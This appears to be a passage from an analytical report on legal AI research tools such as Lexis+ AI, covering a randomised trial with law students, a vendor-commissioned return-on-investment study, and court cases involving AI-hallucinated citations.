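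Randomised trials measure the benefit more directly because they assign the software at random. In one of the first, law students who used GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 trial by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, tested newer tools with 127 law students. The students did six realistic assignments, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview model and some with Vincent AI, a vLex assistant that draws on a legal database.

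The students' productivity rose with AI in five of the six assignments, with significant gains of roughly 38 to 115 percent for Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview. Work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as the work of students who used no AI.

Vincent AI is built on the same principle as Lexis+ AI, so the trial is fairly good evidence that research tools of this kind can speed up legal work without adding invented law. But the trial did not include a LexisNexis product, and students working on set assignments may gain more than experienced lawyers, who already know much of what the software would provide.

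In August 2025 LexisNexis publicised a study by the research firm Forrester, stating in the headline that in-house legal teams had achieved a 284 percent return on investment with Lexis+ AI. A month later, Walsh cited Forrester's work to investors, saying that large law firms could add tens of millions of dollars in revenue and profit.

LexisNexis commissioned the study from Forrester, which produces many such studies for software companies using a standard method. Its consultants interview some of the seller's customers, combine their accounts into an imaginary typical organisation, and estimate that organisation's costs and benefits over several years. The 284 percent return is an estimate for this imaginary organisation, and no real legal department necessarily earned it. The study also has no comparison group of departments without the software.

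A return of 284 percent means benefits of $3.84 for every dollar of cost. As a hypothetical example, suppose a legal department spends $100,000 on software that is estimated to save 2,560 hours of lawyers' time, worth $384,000 at $150 an hour. If only half of those hours go into useful work, the benefit falls to $192,000 and the return to 92 percent. If checking the AI's answers takes up another quarter of the 2,560 hours, the benefit falls to $96,000 and the department loses money. Any estimate that values saved time depends heavily on what people do with it.

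The Forrester result is therefore weak evidence of how much customers gain. Renewals are probably better evidence, because a department that gains nothing has a reason to complain about the price when its contract expires. But a customer may renew for the legal database and put up with the assistant.

### False citations in court

Courts have found AI errors in a rapidly growing number of filings. Vals AI's research report counted more than 370 reported instances worldwide. More recently, *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported a total of more than 1,600, including more than 1,100 in American courts, based on a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Most involve invented citations, which are the easiest errors for an opponent or a judge to catch. Citations to real cases that do not support the argument are harder to notice, so the database probably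 misses many of them.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

LexisNexis tools came up in at least two American cases, but neither case shows that a LexisNexis tool invented a citation. In a fraud case involving Athena Construction Group, a lawyer filed a brief with nine case citations, all of them wrong in some respect. The lawyer had used Grammarly, ProWritingAid and Lexis's cite-checking tool, according to National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025). According to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case*, Judge Amit Mehta called the conduct reckless because the lawyer had not verified the citations, and ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's costs for the motion.

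In the Athena case, the cite-checker should have caught at least some of the nine bad citations. The lawyer may have run it on an earlier draft, ignored its warnings or used it only to correct the format, or the tool may have failed. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these happened. The errors more likely came from the two writing programs than from the cite-checker, which does not normally write anything.

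In the second case, a lawyer questioned about fabricated citations said she routinely used LexisNexis's AI features. The court did not accept this explanation and found no evidence that an established legal research platform had created the citations, according to Spill's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*. Such statements are weak evidence against LexisNexis, because a lawyer in this position has an incentive to blame a respectable product instead of a free chatbot.

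The clearest case about a professional research tool involves CoCounsel, made by LexisNexis's main rival, Thomson Reuters. In *U.S. v. Farris*, in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The authorities were real, but the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Magesh and colleagues had warned about such errors two years earlier, and they still occurred in a newer product with a large legal database behind it. Lexis+ with Protégé works in a broadly similar way, so it would be surprising if it never produced them.

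The court held the lawyer responsible because lawyers must verify what they submit, whatever software they use. A firm that buys Lexis+ with Protégé therefore still has to pay someone to read the cases.
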